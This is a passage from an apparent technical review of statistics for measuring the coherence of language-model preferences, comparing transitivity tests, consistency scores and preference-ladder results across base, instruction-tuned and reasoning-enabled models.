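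In the example, position decides the answer when the preference is weak. The model could be indifferent, but a fixed position bias would produce the same pattern, since it would outweigh small preferences but not large ones. Averaging would improve the fit in either case. Unlike an indifferent model, a biased one may have a small preference between $3,000 and the car that the bias hides. The answer-token probabilities could distinguish the two, since a hidden preference for the car would make the answer A slightly more probable when A is the car than when A is the $3,000.

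### Transitivity when choices are probabilities

Transitivity has more than one version once preferences are probabilities. Let P(AB) be the probability that the model chooses A over B. **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires that

if P(AB) ≥ ½ and P(BC) ≥ ½, then P(AC) ≥ ½

for every way of assigning the names A, B and C to three items. This is ordinary transitivity applied to the more frequent choices. **Strong stochastic transitivity** has the same conditions but demands more:

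P(AC) ≥ max( P(AB), P(BC) )

Strong stochastic transitivity holds automatically in a utility model with the same noise for every item, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. A sensible chooser can still violate it. Suppose a model chooses $11 over $10 with probability 0.99, and $10 over a coffee mug with probability 0.6. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose $11 over the mug with probability at least 0.99, but one more dollar should barely affect its choice between money and the mug, so a probability of 0.61 would be reasonable.

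The **mixture model of transitive preference** starts from a different idea. The chooser has a collection of rankings, draws one at random for each question, and answers according to it. If π(r) is the probability of drawing ranking r, then

P(AB) = Σ π(r), summed over the rankings that place A above B

For three items, such a mixture exists exactly when

0 ≤ P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

again for every assignment of the names. The upper limit is easy to see in an example. If 95% of the rankings place A above B and 95% place B above C, then at least 90% must do both, so P(AC) can't be below 0.9.

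Neither the mixture model nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. A chooser with P(AB) = 0.95, P(BC) = 0.95 and P(AC) = 0.55 satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the mixture model. The pooled answers of the three equal groups of authors described earlier form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity, but they satisfy the mixture model, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. If a base model that imitates many writers passed the mixture test, the result would fit a crowd of consistent authors just as well as one stable ordering.

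### Four choosers compared

Fitted decisiveness is the same average of |2P − 1| as ordinary decisiveness, but takes each P from a fitted utility model instead of the observed win rates. The table below uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which item x has a score u(x) and

P(xy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

The cycle rate is the probability that one answer to each of the three questions forms a cycle.

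| Chooser | P(AB), P(BC), P(AC) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture model | Cycle rate | Decisiveness | Fitted decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Weakly ordered | 0.6, 0.6, 0.58 | Pass | Fail | Pass | 24% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Firmly ordered | 0.95, 0.95, 0.99 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Firmly cyclic | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 86% | 0.90 | 0 |

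The indifferent chooser passes every transitivity test because a model with no preferences can't have contradictory ones, so a pass alone isn't evidence that a model ranks the options. The same chooser does as badly as possible on accuracy, since the majority in its 20 answers is random and no utility can predict it. A base model close to indifference would therefore look perfectly coherent in a study of stochastic transitivity and completely incoherent in one like *Utility Engineering*.

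The weakly ordered chooser clearly ranks A over B over C, but it fails strong stochastic transitivity because A's win rate over C is 0.58 and the required rate is 0.6. Few experiments could detect this failure. With 20 answers per pair, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.11. It would take roughly 4,800 answers per pair for the 0.02 gap to be twice its own standard error. The cycle rate does not help either, because it is almost the same as the indifferent chooser's.

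For the firmly cyclic chooser, each item beats one rival 95% of the time and loses to the other 95% of the time, so all three win half of their trials. A Bradley-Terry fit matches each item's total number of wins, which requires giving all three the same score. Every fitted probability is therefore 0.5 and the fitted decisiveness is 0, as for the indifferent chooser. Their observed decisiveness differs, however, at 0.90 for the cyclic chooser and 0 for the indifferent one.

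This result assumes that the noise is the same for every item. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* gives each item its own variance, so it can fit one of the three pairs by assigning those two items almost no noise and the third a lot. The fitted decisiveness is then 0.3, a third of the observed value. With hundreds of items, the model has less freedom to do this, but low fitted decisiveness can still come from either indifference or conflict.

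### Whether the answers stay the same

A tester may also want to know whether a model's answers change with the wording of the question, the order of the options or the use of reasoning. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the difference between two distributions of answers, P and Q. With M as their average, (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂( P(a)/M(a) ) + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂( Q(a)/M(a) )

where the sums run over the possible answers a. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

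This measure depends strongly on how decisive the model is. If rewording a question moves the probability of choosing the horse from 0.95 to 0.05, the divergence is 0.71. If it moves the probability from 0.6 to 0.4, the preference has also reversed, but the divergence is only 0.03. A change from 0.99 to 0.8 leaves the horse as the favourite but gives a divergence of 0.08, nearly three times as much as the reversal from 0.6 to 0.4. An indifferent model that stays at 0.5 gets the best possible score, 0. A low average divergence can therefore mean that a model has stable preferences or that it has hardly any.

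The distributions also have to be over the items rather than the answer letters. If the tester swaps the positions of a horse and a kayak and the model answers A both times, the divergence is 0 when computed over letters and 1 when computed over items.

### Ladders of better and better options

All the transitivity tests use a fixed list of items. For their test with improved options, Ajayi and colleagues built ladders from outcomes in the *Utility Engineering* list. Each ladder has seven tiers, T1 to T7, which differ in one property. The original outcome is T4, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. The example in the instructions for writing the ladders is a power generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, and human reviewers marked 35 ladders for revision.

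Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then audited 146 ladders on three criteria. The first was that GPT-5.5 preferred the higher tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons, which 123 ladders met. The second was that it put all seven tiers in exactly the intended order, which 109 met. The third was whether each step changed only the intended property. Only nine ladders clearly passed this last test and 22 clearly failed, but the team kept the 115 inconclusive ones unless they failed another test. This left 100 ladders. Because the last test was lenient, some of them may change more than one property, and a model could have a good reason to like a "better" version less.

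In the main experiment, the tested models compared every tier with 30 fixed statements that did not belong to the ladder. Each of the 210 pairs per ladder got 20 trials, ten in each order, for about 420,000 trials per model. The seven win rates of a ladder against one statement form a curve, so each model has 3,000 curves. A coherent model should choose the generator over, say, a kayak at least as often when the generator is better. A curve is strictly monotone if

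p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

where p₁ is the win rate of T1 and so on. The model's strict monotonicity is the share of its curves that meet this condition.

The average score across 16 configurations was 59.5%, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. With reasoning off, the small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%, so the score did not rise steadily with size. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of coherence were probably too strong. Their test is more demanding than one that uses a fixed list, but its score is harder to interpret than it looks.

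### What strict monotonicity misses

The team reports two further statistics to show what kind of failure occurred. The first is R² from isotonic regression, which fits one curve that never falls and another that never rises. R² is the share of the variation explained by the better fit. The second is the Jonckheere-Terpstra test for an upward trend in the individual trials. It compares every trial at a higher tier with every trial at a lower one, adding 1 if the model chose the ladder statement only at the higher tier, ½ if it made the same choice both times, and 0 otherwise. The trend is significant if the total is much larger than expected by chance.

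The next table applies all three to some simple curves.

| Win rates from T1 to T7 | Strictly monotone | Isotonic R² | Significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at every tier | Pass | Undefined | No |
| 0.5 at every tier | Pass | Undefined | No |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75, 0.90 | Fail | 0.9996 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | Fail | 1 | No |

A curve stuck at 0 or at 1 passes because it never falls. A flat curve may be reasonable, since perhaps no generator is good enough to beat curing a child's illness, but it provides no evidence that the model responds to quality. A model that always answers A produces the second curve, so its strict monotonicity would be 100%. The third curve, Ajayi and colleagues' own example of a failure, rises from 0.10 to 0.90 but fails because of one dip of 0.02. The last curve runs in the wrong direction but has a perfect R², so R² needs to be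 paired with a test of direction.

The published results suggest that this is a real problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had some of the highest scores for strict monotonicity, 80% with reasoning on and 76% with it off, but the two lowest rates of significant trends, 58% and 64%. Its average curves were notably flat. The one base checkpoint in the study had a strict monotonicity of only 10%, but 87% of its curves had a significant upward trend. Across all 16 configurations, the two statistics correlate at about −0.54. Ranking models by strict monotonicity would therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by how often they respond to improvement.

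The precision of the win rates also affects whether a curve passes. Ajayi and colleagues ran every trial at temperature 0, so with reasoning off, most win rates should be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. Neighbouring tiers are often tied, and ties pass. If the tester reads probabilities directly, exact ties are rare and a dip of 0.001 is enough for a curve to fail. Independent sampling also produces dips through random error. An indifferent model passes on every curve if its win rates are exactly 0.5, but on only about 0.2% of curves if each win rate comes from 20 random draws.

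Repeated answers can also make a trend look highly significant when it rests on a single answer, because the trend test treats the 20 trials as independent. If a model chooses the ladder statement only at T7 and only when it comes first, the data contain ten wins at T7 and none in the other 120 trials. If all 140 trials were independent, the chance of all ten wins falling at T7 would be about three in ten billion. But the model has answered only 14 different questions and chosen the ladder statement in one of them, and the chance of that one being at T7 is one in seven.

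A separate analysis supports the view that the tiers do influence the choices. For each ladder, the team fitted a logistic regression,

log-odds of choosing the ladder statement = α + β(t − 4) + γ_c

where t is the tier and γ_c allows for how hard comparison statement c is to beat. They trained it on 80% of the pairs and predicted the choices on the rest. The score was AUC, the probability that the regression rates a random trial in which the model chose the ladder statement above a random trial in which it did not. The average was 0.92, compared with 0.66 when they shuffled the tiers. (AUC depends on decisiveness too, because nobody can predict single choices well when their probabilities are all close to one half.)

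When asked directly which of two tiers they preferred, the models also chose the higher one 97% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues take this to mean that the dips are contradictions within a model's own preferences. But the difference between two tiers may be obvious when a model compares them directly and negligible when it compares either one with something unrelated. The dips would then be noise around a rising curve, much like the example with the dip of 0.02. The team accepts that models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring tiers.

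### Which statistics to report together

A tester should report at least the observed decisiveness and a test of weak stochastic transitivity, which together are enough to tell the four choosers apart. Fitted decisiveness can't replace the observed value. The tester should also report position bias.

Held-out accuracy and cycle rates should be compared with those of a simulated chooser that follows the fitted ordering and is as decisive as the model. For ladders, strict monotonicity should be reported with the share of completely flat curves, the average rise from T1 to T7, and the size of the dips. A dip counts as a contradiction only if it is larger than the error in the win rates, which depends on the number of independent answers, not the number of repeated calls.

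Comparing two models, such as a base model and its tuned version, also requires using the same pairs and measuring win rates the same way for both. Reading probabilities from one and sampling at temperature 0 from the other could create a large difference in strict monotonicity between two models with identical preferences. Finally, none of these statistics shows which options a model ranks higher. If tuning reversed a model's ranking, every measure of coherence in the first table would stay the same, and only a rank correlation between the two orderings would reveal the change.

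## Comparing base checkpoints with their instruction-tuned versions

Studies that put the same questions to base models and their tuned versions seem to contradict each other, but they measured consistency differently. Two studies, from 2024 and 2025, found the base models more consistent, while a third, from 2026, found one base model far less consistent than its tuned version. A model with hardly any preferences would score very well on the measures used in the first two studies and very badly on the one used in the third.

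### Yes-or-no questions about values

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested base and tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi, models with 34 to 70 billion parameters that are now several generations old. GPT-4 wrote the questions, about 8,000 counting translations and rewordings, on topics such as euthanasia, women's rights and Thanksgiving. A typical question is "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" These questions don't compare two items, so the answers can't be ranked or tested for transitivity. Moore and colleagues label each answer as supporting or opposing the topic. A model is topic-consistent if its answers to different questions about a topic take the same side.

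They read the probabilities of the answer letters and find the centroid of a model's answers on a topic, which is the distribution with the lowest average Jensen-Shannon divergence from all of them. The inconsistency score is the answers' average distance from this centroid. It runs from 0, for identical answers, to about 0.46, for a model that is certain every time but supports the topic on half of the questions and opposes it on the other half. (That maximum matches the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms, so the scores are on a different scale from a plain base-2 divergence.)

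On American topics in English, the tuned Llama 3 70B had an average topic inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for its base model. The paper's claim that the base model is about 60% more consistent comes from these figures. The other tuned models were also less consistent than their base models, both on topics and on rewordings of a single question. For Llama 3, the paper's text and a chart caption contradict each other on which version was more consistent across rewordings.

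A model that gave support and opposition equal probability on every question would score a perfect 0. Moore and colleagues designed their measure this way to distinguish a model with "equal credence in both answers every time" from one that gives opposite answers with certainty. The table shows the scores for some simple cases, each with two questions on one topic.

| Probability of supporting the topic, question 1 and question 2 | Changes sides? | Inconsistency |
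|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | No | 0 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | Yes | 0.12 |
| 0.95 and 0.71 | No | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | Yes | 0.44 |

The base Llama 3's average of 0.12 could therefore come from a model that keeps switching between supporting and opposing the topic, but never strongly, or equally from one that always supports it and varies only in how strongly.

The base model's scores varied little across topics, which suggests that its answers were uncertain. Its scores all lay between 0.07 and 0.20, while the tuned model's ran from 0 to 0.45. A score of 0.45 is possible only if nearly every answer is close to certain. The tuned model scored 0 on women's rights, where the base model scored about 0.1. If the base model had firm and stable preferences, it should have scored close to 0 on at least a few topics, but it never did. Its average is better because it had no very high scores on topics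 like euthanasia, and a model with uncertain answers can hardly get such scores.

The human results show how much the firmness of answers affects the score. Eighty-four people answered the topic questions and averaged 0.29, worse than either version of Llama 3. But they could only say yes or no, and the measure treats each such answer as completely certain. When Moore and colleagues used entropy instead, counting only the most probable answer to each question, the gap between people and models shrank. Repeating this calculation separately for base and tuned models would show how much of the 60% remains.

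A bias towards yes is another possible explanation. The base models needed a worked example before they would answer properly, and the example was "Is this a question?" with the answer yes. A model that said yes to every question with probability 0.67 would score 0 on rewordings, and 0.12 on a topic where yes means support for half of the questions and opposition for the rest. Moore and colleagues found a bias towards yes, but it is probably not the main cause, because overall consistency barely changed when they kept only the questions where yes means support.

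The tuned model's high scores don't always indicate a contradiction, either. The paper lists five questions on euthanasia. Three are about whether it is acceptable, whether people have a right to it and whether it should be legal. The other two are about whether legal euthanasia could be misused or lead down a slippery slope. Many supporters who want safeguards would say yes to all five, which counts as three answers in favour and two against. A model that answered this way with certainty would score about 0.45, and the tuned Llama 3 scored about 0.4.

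### Violations of transitivity in choices between gambles

Song and colleagues' results appear to favour base models even more clearly. They gave five base and five tuned Llama models five sets of gambles, each in six formats. This produced 300 data sets, each with a count out of 20 for each of the ten pairs of gambles. They tested every data set for weak stochastic transitivity and for the mixture model of transitive preference, running 600 tests in total.

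Each test produced a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two statistical models predict the data. One assumed a form of transitivity, and the other allowed any choice probabilities. Song and colleagues counted a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and one below 0.316 as a violation. They found only 11 violations, all in instruction-tuned models. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six occurred when the prompt wrote the odds as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign.

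The 11 violations came from ten data sets, because one data set failed both tests. If those ten had been randomly distributed among the 300 data sets, the chance that all of them came from tuned models would have been about one in 1,200. The evidence is weaker than this, because most of the violations come from a single model and so are far from independent.

An indifferent model would also have passed these tests. For constraints of this kind, and with a uniform prior, the Bayes factor is

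BF = (share of the posterior that satisfies the constraints) / (share of all possible probabilities that satisfies them)

where the posterior is the distribution of choice probabilities that remains plausible given the data. With five gambles, Song and colleagues put the denominator at 5% for the mixture model and 12% for weak stochastic transitivity. The highest possible factors are therefore about 20 and 8.5.

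If a model splits 10–10 on every pair, the plausible probabilities cluster around one half, well inside the region the mixture model allows. When every probability is exactly one half, P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) is 0.5, midway between the limits of 0 and 1. Roughly 95% of the posterior satisfies all the limits, so the Bayes factor is about 0.95/0.05, or 19.

Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which gamble in each pair is more likely to be chosen, and a 10–10 split gives no information about that. Ten pairs have 1,024 possible patterns of preference, of which 120 (12%) are consistent with a ranking of the gambles. If every pair splits 10–10, all the patterns are as likely after the data as before, so the probability of transitivity stays at 12% and the Bayes factor is 1.

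Firmer choosers get a different pair of numbers, of which those for the mixture model are approximate.

| Choices on every pair, out of 20 | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each gamble | 1 | 19 |
| 14 for the higher-ranked gamble | 7 | 15 |
| 20 for the higher-ranked gamble | 8.5 | 2 or 3 |

The mixture model does badly in the last row because near-certain choices lie at the edge of the region it allows. A decisive language model can therefore fail this test even if its preferences contain no cycles, while an indifferent one can hardly fail it.

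Ten of the 11 violations were of this kind. Only one of the 150 data sets from tuned models gave substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity, the test that detects cycles. Because the tuned models mostly broke a limit on how choice probabilities may combine, and did so rarely, it is misleading to summarize the result as "only the tuned models were intransitive."

The paper's tally of which statistical model fitted best supports the same conclusion. The mixture model consistently fitted base models best, as expected if their choice probabilities are near one half. The best fit varied more among tuned models, especially the large ones, and for one of them, Llama 3 70B Instruct, weak stochastic transitivity fitted better than the mixture model. Firmer choices explain the violations better than Song and colleagues' suggestion that tuning may have made answers to the same question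 more variable. More variable answers would move the win rates towards one half, where both tests are easier to pass.

These results don't prove that the base models were indifferent. The paper reports violations and best-fitting models but not win rates, and the mixture model would also have fit best if the base models had a mild preference of 14 to 6 on every pair. Choosing at random fits the results less well, because by a rough calculation, random variation around 10–10 would push the factor for weak stochastic transitivity below 0.316 in several of every hundred data sets, and none of the 150 base data sets fell that low. Always picking Gamble 1 would fit better, since it gives exactly 10–10 once the orders are pooled. If the base models did this, we can't infer anything about their preferences from the test.

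### The two versions of GLM-4.5

Ajayi and colleagues ran their test with ladders of progressively better options on the base and instruction-tuned versions of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Tuning improved coherence enormously on their main measure but made little difference on the others.

| Measure | Base | Tuned, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | 10.1% | 79.5% |
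| Isotonic R² | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Curves with a significant upward trend | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| AUC when predicting new choices | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| AUC after shuffling the tiers | 0.59 | 0.70 |

A score of 10.1% is low but far above chance. Seven random values with no ties can come in 5,040 orders, and only one of them rises at every step. The base model passed on about 300 of the 3,000 curves, while a model whose slight preferences were unrelated to the tiers would be expected to pass on fewer than one.

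The base model wasn't indifferent, either. With 20 trials per tier and win rates around one half, a steadily rising curve has to gain about 0.2 between the worst tier and the best for the trend to be significant. If the team assumed 20 trials, as it did for the other models, most of the base model's curves must have risen at least that much. The supplement does not explain how the team converted the base model's probabilities into the trial counts that the trend test requires. If the team assumed many more trials, a much smaller rise would have been enough.

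The supplement also describes the base model as having a strong but "wrongly-directed" trend, which would mean that it preferred the worse options. This is probably a mistake, because the trend test counts only upward trends and the main text describes the average curves as generally rising for every model except Claude Opus 4.6. The paper doesn't resolve the conflict, and isotonic R² and AUC can't either, since they are just as high for a falling curve as for a rising one.

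The larger problem is that the team measured the two versions differently. For the base model they read the answer-token probabilities. For the tuned model they used repeated answers at temperature 0. Imagine a model that chooses a ladder's statement, from the worst tier to the best, with these probabilities:

0.42, 0.44, 0.43, 0.52, 0.55, 0.54, 0.60

Read directly, this curve fails because of two dips of 0.01. At temperature 0, provided that position has no effect, the win rates become

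0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1

and the curve passes. Nothing about the model's preferences has changed.

Ties also raise the score that a model can get by chance. Suppose a model rejected the ladder statement with probability 0.95 at each tier and repeated that answer in all 20 trials. About 74% of its curves would count as monotone, mostly because they stayed at 0 throughout. The tuned GLM-4.5 clearly did better than this. Of its curves, 79.5% were monotone and 79.1% had a significant upward trend, so at least 58.6% had both, although repeated answers may have inflated the significance of some trends. Flat curves therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two versions, but ties on otherwise rising curves might explain much of it.

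The gap looks smaller when measured by AUC. Knowing the tier raised AUC by 0.20 for the base model and 0.24 for the tuned model. The base model's total AUC was lower, as expected from its less decisive choices.

The tuned version picked the better tier in 98.6% of direct comparisons between two tiers of a ladder, so it could distinguish better tiers from worse ones. Ajayi and colleagues did not have the hardware to run this check on the base model. Its dips may be contradictions, or it may have failed to distinguish neighbouring tiers.

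On the project's website, Ajayi and colleagues nevertheless call the result "strong support" for the view that a base model is a superposition of many personas, among which post-training selects. This doesn't follow as directly as it seems to. Let persona k choose the ladder statement at tier t with probability p_k(t), and let the base model adopt that persona with probability w_k. The base model's win rate is then

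p(t) = Σ w_k p_k(t)

If no persona's curve ever falls, and the weights stay the same from tier to tier, the average can't fall either. A crowd of coherent personas would pass the ladder test. (Mixing consistent authors can produce a cycle over a fixed list, but not a dip on a ladder that everyone climbs in the same direction.)

The persona view can still explain the dips if we add the assumption that the wording of each tier evokes different personas, which would shift the weights between tiers. On the website's example ladder, the lowest tier describes a faint flicker of contentment and the highest a happiness so intense that it brings tears, and these could well come from different kinds of writing. Personas might also disagree about which end of a ladder is the top, which is easy to imagine on the 29 ladders about American politics. Both ideas are testable, but a score of 10.1% is no evidence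 for either over noise in the probabilities.

### An explanation that fits all three results

The studies' findings are compatible if base models have mild preferences and tuned models have firm ones. Suppose most of a base model's choice probabilities lie between 0.3 and 0.7 and shift a little with the wording. Its answers on a topic would be close together because they are all near one half, so it would rate as consistent on Moore and colleagues' measure and satisfy the mixture model. Its ladder curves would rise, but small dips would make most of them fail when the tester reads the probabilities directly.

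If tuning pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, answers on opposite sides of a topic would end up much further apart, and near-certain choices would sometimes violate the limits of the mixture model. On the ladders, the small dips would become ties when the tester samples at temperature 0. Tuning would then make a model look less consistent in the first two studies and much more consistent in the third, without changing which options it favours.

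This is a hypothesis, pieced together from results on different models and kinds of question. None of the three papers tests it directly by comparing the decisiveness of a base model with that of its tuned version. It is also incomplete, because tuning changes some of the answers as well as how firmly the model gives them. Moore and colleagues chart the topics on which each base model and its tuned version disagree most, but say these changes are hard to explain without the tuning data, which the developers had not released.

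The trend in the GLM-4.5 base model is the most useful observation for the dispute between pre-training and post-training. If the supplement's remark about direction is a mistake, a base model responded to better and worse versions of an outcome in most of its curves, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that preferences have no order at all before tuning. The trend is little evidence of whether that order extends across unrelated outcomes, such as a kayak and a cure for a disease, because it is measured within one ladder at a time. The 69-point gap in strict monotonicity should not count as evidence that post-training creates coherence until someone has measured both versions in the same way.

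### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Testers should give both versions the same pairs of options, in the same words and in both orders. Song and colleagues came closest to this by giving base and tuned models the same opening of an answer to complete. Moore and colleagues gave a worked example only to the models that needed one, mainly the base models. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) reports that the values measured in language models vary widely when the prompt or option format changes, even if the meaning stays the same. A tester can run the tuned model in both its own format and the base model's plain-text format. If those two sets of results differ as much as the base and tuned models' results do, the format may be responsible for the difference between the models.

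The two models also have to be scored the same way. GLM-4.5 has open weights, so a tester could fix Ajayi and colleagues' comparison by reading the tuned model's token probabilities too. Their run of the base model cost about $228, and the same procedure on the tuned version shouldn't cost vastly more. An even cheaper fix is to take the base model's more probable letter as its answer for each order of the options, which has the same effect as sampling at temperature 0. If the base model's strict monotonicity then rose from 10% to near 80%, the gap would have come from the scoring. If it stayed low, the case for post-training would be much stronger.

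Firmness is harder to hold fixed because tuning changes it. The tester can adjust for it afterwards by averaging each pair's log-odds over the two orders, then multiplying all of the tuned model's log-odds by one constant below 1, chosen so that its average decisiveness equals the base model's. The scaling never changes which option is the favourite. A tuned model that flips between 0.99 and 0.01 on two questions about a topic has an inconsistency of 0.44 on Moore and colleagues' measure. Dividing its log-odds by 6.6 changes the probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33 and lowers the inconsistency to 0.12, the base Llama 3's average.

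This adjustment does not affect weak stochastic transitivity or strict monotonicity, as long as the tester uses exact probabilities. They need a different safeguard, because a dip of 0.01 matters more on a curve that rises by 0.05 than on one that rises by 0.8. For both versions, the tester can report each dip as a share of the curve's total rise. To estimate how large a dip wording alone can cause, the tester can reword each tier without changing its meaning and measure how far the probabilities move.

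Both versions should also answer factual comparisons in the same format. If the base model does well on those but badly on comparisons between outcomes, a lack of settled preferences is a more plausible explanation than a problem with the format.

Even a perfectly matched pair of checkpoints would show only the combined effect of all the training stages between them. Separating the effects of each stage requires intermediate checkpoints, such as those of Olmo 3. The tester should compare the content of the preferences as well as their coherence. A rank correlation between the base and tuned orderings would show whether tuning strengthened an existing ordering or replaced it, provided the tester also repeats the measurement on each version to check how consistent the results are.

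## Testing what reasoning adds

Switching a model's written reasoning on and off shows what the writing does, but not what reasoning training did to the model's direct answers. To measure the effect of the training, the tester needs two checkpoints of the model, one from just before that training and one from just after, both answering with reasoning off. If C is any measure of coherence,

C(after, on) − C(before, off) = [C(after, on) − C(after, off)] + [C(after, off) − C(before, off)]

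The first bracket is the effect of writing out the reasoning, and the second is the effect of reasoning training on direct answers. Suppose a model scores 50 before reasoning training, 75 afterwards with reasoning off, and 78 with reasoning on. Reasoning training added 25 points, and writing out the reasoning added 3 more. A tester who only compared the trained model with reasoning on and off would find the 3-point gain and might conclude that reasoning hardly matters.

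Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason mixes the effect of writing out reasoning with the effect of different training. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared the thinking and instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B "to isolate the role of deliberation". But the two versions had different post-training, so their answers could differ even if neither wrote any reasoning. The same team's tests of Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, switch reasoning on and off in the same model. None of the studies below measures how reasoning training changes the answers a model gives without reasoning. Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints would suit such a test. If a checkpoint always reasons before answering, the tester can insert an empty reasoning passage and let the model answer from there.

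### Six models with reasoning on and off

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models on their ladders of progressively better options, with reasoning off and on. The table's last column shows how much knowing the tier raises AUC above its value with shuffled tiers.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, off → on | Curves with a significant upward trend, off → on | AUC gain from the tier, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
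| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 0.24 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 0.26 → 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 0.18 → 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 0.24 → 0.26 |

Strict monotonicity rose by 17 to 33 points with reasoning in the GPT-5.4 family. Nano, the smallest of the three models, scored higher with reasoning than the full-size GPT-5.4 did without it, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning seems to matter more than scale. That conclusion depends heavily on the GPT-5.4 family, because the changes in the other three models were +4, +2 and −9 points, an average of −1.

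With reasoning on, the share of curves with a significant upward trend fell in all six models. Since flat curves count as monotone, reasoning could have raised the monotonicity scores by making models ignore the tiers more often. For Nano, the published figures rule this out as the whole explanation. With reasoning on, 58.2% of its curves were monotone and 76.8% had an upward trend, so at least 35% had both properties. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% did. If the trend test is accurate, the share of Nano's curves with both properties therefore rose by at least 9.7 points. The same calculation is inconclusive for the other five models. For Mini, for example, the share was at least 44% with reasoning on and at most 54% with it off. The raw data would allow a direct count.

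Reasoning might flatten a curve by leading the model to compare kinds of outcomes. If the model writes that no power generator matters as much as a sick child, it will reject the generator at every tier. Nemotron's results fit this account. With reasoning off, knowing which comparison statement was used barely helped predict the model's choices once the tiers were shuffled (an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). With reasoning on, the AUC rose to 0.66, and knowing the tier improved predictions by less than before.

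The prompt also differed between the two conditions. With reasoning off, it told the model to respond with only "A" or "B". With reasoning on, it told the model to take its time, reason through the question and finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". Some of the difference in results could come from these instructions. To rule this out, a tester could use the short prompt in both conditions, since a model with reasoning on can still think before replying with one letter. Running the longer prompt with reasoning off would then show whether asking for reasoning has the same effect as the built-in mode.

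The GPT-5.4 models also had a lower output limit with reasoning on, at 150 tokens for Nano and Mini and 200 for the full-size model, compared with 3,000 for the other three models. If the limit covered hidden reasoning, the GPT-5.4 models would sometimes have run out of tokens before answering. Ajayi and colleagues drop answers they can't read, which would leave the decisions that took little reasoning and were presumably easier. Fewer answers would also make a trend harder to detect, so the limit could explain both the higher monotonicity and the weaker trends. Counting the dropped answers would show whether this happened.

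GLM-4.5's fall may also be partly an artefact. Even at temperature 0, a long chain of reasoning has many points where small rounding differences can change a word and, eventually, the answer. Win rates of 1 and 1 might become 0.95 and 0.9, and the curve would fail. With reasoning on, GLM-4.5's isotonic R² barely moved (0.957 to 0.955) and its choices became slightly easier to predict from the tiers, as expected if many of the new failures were small dips. However, when choosing directly between two tiers of a ladder, GLM-4.5 fell from 98.6% to 97.5% and Nemotron from 97.7% to 94.2%, so reasoning can also make a model fail comparisons it otherwise gets right.

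### Choices that have a right answer

Tak and colleagues found a more uniform benefit from reasoning. Across the model families they tested, models with reasoning enabled complied more often with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which together guarantee that a chooser ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

The four tests measure rather different things:

- **Completeness.** The model chooses between two options twice, with the order swapped, and should give the same answer. One pair is $100 today and $105 tomorrow.
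- **Transitivity.** The model makes all three comparisons among three options, and its answers should not form a cycle. One set compares telling a lie that saves a life with telling the truth or staying silent when either results in a death.
- **Continuity.** The model chooses between a sure $20 and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5, its choice should switch only once.
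- **Independence.** Mixing the same third outcome into both options should not reverse a preference. If the model prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when the remaining 33% pays $10 in both cases.

In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt includes an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so the questions have right answers. A model that can calculate an expected value will switch to the lottery once p passes 50%, whether or not it has any preferences of its own. Better results on these two tests show that reasoning helps with the arithmetic, but they provide little evidence about where preferences come from.

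The completeness and transitivity tests address the question more directly, since they don't always give the model a goal. But they also have a weakness: they allow the answer "Indifferent", and a model that always gives that answer can't produce a cycle. Counting the "Indifferent" answers separately with reasoning on and off would show how much of the improvement came from firmer choices.

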